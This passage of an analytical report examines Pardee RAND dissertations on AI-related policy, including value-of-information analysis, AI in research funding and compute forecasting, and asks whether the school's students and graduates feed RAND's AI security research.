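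Wong and colleagues also concluded that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, which complicates Marcinek's advice on cheap mobilisation. American troops stationed in a threatened country deter partly because an attacker would have to kill some of them, after which the United States could hardly stay out. If robots replaced them, the attacker could destroy the robots and reasonably hope for a muted response like Russia's when it lost its drone. The United States might avoid this by sending robots alongside its troops instead of in their place, but it would save less on mobilisation.

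## Forecasting, compute policy and the link to RAND's AI research

In Marcinek's work, governments have to act before they know what an opponent will do. David Manheim, another doctoral student at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, wrote his dissertation on how much it is worth spending to learn more before acting. Decision theorists call this the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in a decision from learning a given fact before making it.

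### What information is worth

Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 203* uses the example of a school planning an outdoor fundraiser. The school will spend $1,000 and take in $2,000 in sales if it stays dry. If it rains, the school will sell nothing and lose the $1,000. With a 20 percent chance of rain, the event is worth 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $600 on average, so the school should go ahead.

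If the school knew the weather for certain before spending anything, it would hold the event on dry days and cancel it on wet ones, for an average of 0.8 × $1,000 = $800. Perfect information is therefore worth $200, and no forecast can be worth more. The table adds two imperfect forecasters, each equally accurate on wet and dry days.

| Forecast | Average result | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
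| None | $600 | – |
| Right 80 percent of the time | $600 | $0 |
| Right 90 percent of the time | $700 | $100 |
| Always right | $800 | $200 |

The forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time is worth nothing to the school. When this forecaster predicts rain, it rains only half the time, because dry days are so much more common. Holding the event is then worth $0 on average, the same as cancelling. The school gains nothing by listening, because information has value only if it can lead to a better decision.

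Manheim was at the school from September 2012 to December 2017, according to Impactio's *David Manheim*. His conference poster, *What Do You Need to Know to Find What You Need* (Manheim, 2016), applied the idea to policy research. Researchers usually decide how much data to collect by asking what sample would give a statistically significant result. Manheim argued that they should ask how the data would help with the decision.

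In the dissertation he tried some of the more complex mathematical tools for this, such as Bayesian networks, which map how uncertain facts depend on one another, and Markov chain Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates probabilities from a very large number of random draws. Two chapters cover systems for detecting disease outbreaks and giving early warning of terrorism.

In *When To Find More Information*, published in December 2019, Manheim (2019) advised readers never to use the tools and to skip all but about five pages of his dissertation. He recommended instead spending a few minutes thinking about which unknown facts would change the decision and what it would take to learn them. For example, someone who sees a 50 percent chance of enjoying a career in finance could spend a summer as an intern to find out. But a 15-minute conversation with a person in the field might move the estimate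 to 90 or 10 percent, and at 10 percent the internship is unnecessary.

This is sensible advice for choosing a career, but it applies less well to government. Manheim made an exception for decisions worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, where further analysis can pay for itself even if the choice is close. Restrictions on exports of AI chips are easily in that range. He also revised his dismissal of one of his case studies, conceding in a later comment under *When To Find More Information* that good systems for detecting outbreaks had proved more important than he had implied two years earlier.

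By June 2023 Manheim was applying the idea to AI. In an online debate about a forecast that gave transformative artificial general intelligence less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043, he recommended *Value of Information* as a way to think about such estimates. He also cited the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that a Bayesian network makes it unnecessary to put confidence intervals around probabilities. On this view, a person who can't decide between 1 percent and 20 percent should identify the facts behind the doubt and add them to the network. Manheim made the comment more than five years after leaving the school, and it is not evidence that his dissertation dealt with AI.

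### AI in research funding

Hamad Al-Ibrahim's *The Potential for Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Funding Research* examines how funding agencies could use AI to choose among research proposals. It treats AI as an administrative tool and is only marginally about governing it. Al-Ibrahim submitted the dissertation in March 2024, and RAND published it as RGSDA3387-1 on 4 June, less than three months later, whereas Marcinek's took three years to be published. Al-Ibrahim's committee was Steven Popper (chair), Osonde Osoba and Luke Matthews, and Jonathan Grant was an external reader.

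Al-Ibrahim started with 460 agencies in Belgium, China, Israel, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. He narrowed them to 30 that differed in size, field and type of funder, and found enough information on 25. The sample is uneven, with seven Swedish agencies among the 30 but only two Chinese ones, and he searched mainly in English. The dissertation gives two figures, 376 and 397, for the number of agencies that met his entry criteria. He then interviewed 17 people, most of them managers or directors at funding agencies and universities.

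He found that most agencies made little use of AI. The National Natural Science Foundation of China was an exception, but he could find few details about how it used AI. He saw the best opportunities for AI in matching proposals to expert reviewers and in sorting large numbers of applications, with people still making the decisions.

To demonstrate the technology, Al-Ibrahim invented 500 proposals and gave them random scores. A fixed rule marked a proposal for funding if it scored above 0.5 on both innovation and return on investment and below 0.5 on risk. He then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to reproduce those decisions, and used a method called SHAP to measure how much each score influenced the model's predictions. A proposal's fit with the agency's strategy had little influence because the rule ignored it. Since the proposals and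 scores were invented, the results are not evidence of what real reviewers value.

In a second demonstration, an algorithm sorted research abstracts into five groups by their wording. One group combined abstracts on climate change and farming, virtual reality in schools, and stock-market prediction. Al-Ibrahim thought the output would help programme managers organise their reviews, but few managers would send those three proposals to the same panel.

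He named the reliance on simulated data as the study's primary limitation, called the results "suggestive rather than definitive", and asked for a trial with real reviews. The survey of agencies and the interviews are therefore more useful as evidence about research funding.

### Where RAND studies compute and forecasting

No dissertation in the series is known to be mainly about AI forecasting or compute policy, which governs the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI systems through measures such as export controls. One may still exist, especially on forecasting, which could easily be listed under a broader heading such as decision analysis. Finding out would require checking every title in the catalogue.

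RAND studies compute at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND says this research measures the compute that frontier AI needs and looks for ways to use compute as a policy tool. RAND formed CAST on 1 October 2025 by merging its Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) with the Meselson Center, which had worked on biological threats. CAST is part of the Global and Emerging Risks division, whose new director RAND announced in *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

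Lennart Heim led RAND's compute team, first at TASP and then at CAST. He had trained as a computer engineer and co-founded Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Just Security's *Lennart Heim* also lists him as a professor of policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. He worked at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025 and is now an independent researcher.

In *Forecasting Like a Pro*, a RAND interview from December 2024, Heim described a project on what 70 years of trends implied for the future of machine-learning compute. He and his colleagues had found exponential growth, and he thought policymakers needed to hear about such a trend early. He also noted that export controls rest on forecasts that AI systems will keep needing compute and that AI hardware will improve.

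Suppose a legislature wants to regulate any model trained with ten times as much compute as today's largest. If the compute used for the largest models doubles every six months, the first model will reach that threshold in about 20 months. If it doubles every year, that will take about 40 months. A legislature that needs two years to write the rule would be too late in the first case but in time in the second. If the legislators would follow the same timetable in either case, a forecast of compute growth is of no use to them, however accurate it is.

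Heim learned forecasting on CSET-Foretell, a public platform that later became INFER-Pub and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Participants estimate the probability of future events, and RAND recognises those with the best records, including Heim, as "Pro Forecasters". A good forecaster needs to be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Heim was part of a group that correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but calibration can only be measured over many questions, so one correct prediction is weak evidence of it.

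He also taught a course on AI governance at the school, where he assigned the "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters", a set of rules associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on unusually accurate forecasters. Students could therefore learn about compute and forecasting from someone who worked on both, though no dissertation is known to have resulted.

### Do the dissertations feed RAND's AI research?

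A course taught by a RAND researcher links the school to RAND's AI work, but the knowledge passes from RAND to the students. The dissertation series contributes to RAND's research only if ideas or people also move from the school to RAND. The evidence differs for shared staff, student work on projects, reuse of dissertations, and graduates' careers.

Other researchers besides Heim have worked in both RAND's research programs and its graduate school. Jeff Alstott, the founding director of TASP, was also a professor of policy analysis at RAND, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025). Henry Willis, who leads CAST's work on biological risk and resilience, now holds the same title at the school. RAND also lists Brandon De Bruhl, an adjunct analyst who studies how AI and cryptocurrencies affect public finance and national security, as a professor there.

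There is fairly little overlap between CAST's leaders and the school. Of the eight people RAND lists as the centre's leaders, only Willis is also listed as a professor at the school, though three of the others run operations, a role that would not normally come with a professorship. No CAST leader is documented as having supervised a published dissertation on AI. None of the six committee members who approved Marcinek's and Al-Ibrahim's dissertations is on the list of leaders, although some may have worked with the centre in other ways.

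CAST states that it engages students from the RAND School, and two current doctoral students are closely connected to its subjects. RAND's profile of Aris Richardson describes her as a Technology and Security Policy Scholar who has worked on international strategy for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. She is also interested in US-China competition and compute regulation. Her title resembles CAST's old name, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish who pays for the scholarship.

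Gaurav Sett was a fellow at TASP, the AI centre, before starting his doctorate at the school, so he already knew the field. His research focuses on frontier AI and national security, according to RAND's *Gaurav Sett*.

Either student might write the first RAND dissertation on compute policy or loss of control, but their profiles list interests rather than dissertation titles. Doctoral students often change subject, and some never finish. As assistant policy researchers, both have probably worked on some of RAND's AI projects, but the profiles do not specify which, and their contributions are undocumented. Donors support much of CAST's research, and the centre initiates most of it itself, so students there may have more freedom to pursue long-term questions than those working for a paying client.

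**Dissertations in RAND's reports.** The series would feed RAND's research most directly if RAND's reports drew on the dissertations, but there is no documented example of this. Reports on similar subjects are easy to find. *Navigating Uncertainty in Public Health Decisionmaking* (Awan, Faherty and Willis, 2023) applied value of information to the detection of disease outbreaks, one of the subjects of Manheim's dissertation. But Willis had been working on the problem since at least 2014, when he and Melinda Moore published *Improving the Value of Analysis for Biosurveillance*. Manheim was still a student then, so he may have taken the subject from RAND's researchers.

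Marcinek's work also closely parallels a 2025 study by the RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, who examined six ways AI could cause a war. One was that AI might lower the human and material costs of aggression, which overlaps with Marcinek's argument about the economic cost of war. They thought AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly. RAND had not yet published Marcinek's dissertation. They may have known of the unpublished version, but they did not need it, because the cost of war is a standard factor in theories of conflict.

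A reader could check for reuse of the dissertations by searching the reference lists of RAND's AI reports for dissertation numbers. A citation would show only that the later researchers knew the work. A report whose analysis used Marcinek's model or Gutierrez's list of regulatory gaps would be stronger evidence.

After graduating, Gutierrez went to Arizona State University and then to the Future of Life Institute. Manheim became an independent researcher and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Haifa's School of Public Health. Marcinek's post at Livermore overlapped with her doctorate, so it doesn't show where she went afterwards, and Al-Ibrahim's later career is undocumented. None of the four is known to have joined RAND's AI security centre or a government after graduating. Four people are too small a sample to describe the school's graduates as a whole, and some who wrote on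 other subjects may have since moved into AI policy.

In a TASP job advertisement, RAND claims that "our alumni" have gone on to important roles at the White House's National Security Council, the American and British AI safety institutes, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. These alumni are former members of the centre, not graduates of the school. The advertised residencies last one year, renewable up to three, and at the most junior level RAND asked for a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. People in such posts have usually finished their studies elsewhere, and many will leave within a few years because the posts are temporary.

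The two groups can overlap, as Sett's case shows, but the advertisement does not include names, numbers or degrees, so readers cannot tell whether any of those people attended the school, even if every destination is accurate. RAND was also trying to attract applicants, so it had reason to mention the most prestigious employers and leave out the rest. Finding out where the school's graduates go would require a list of each year's graduates with their first jobs and their positions some years later.
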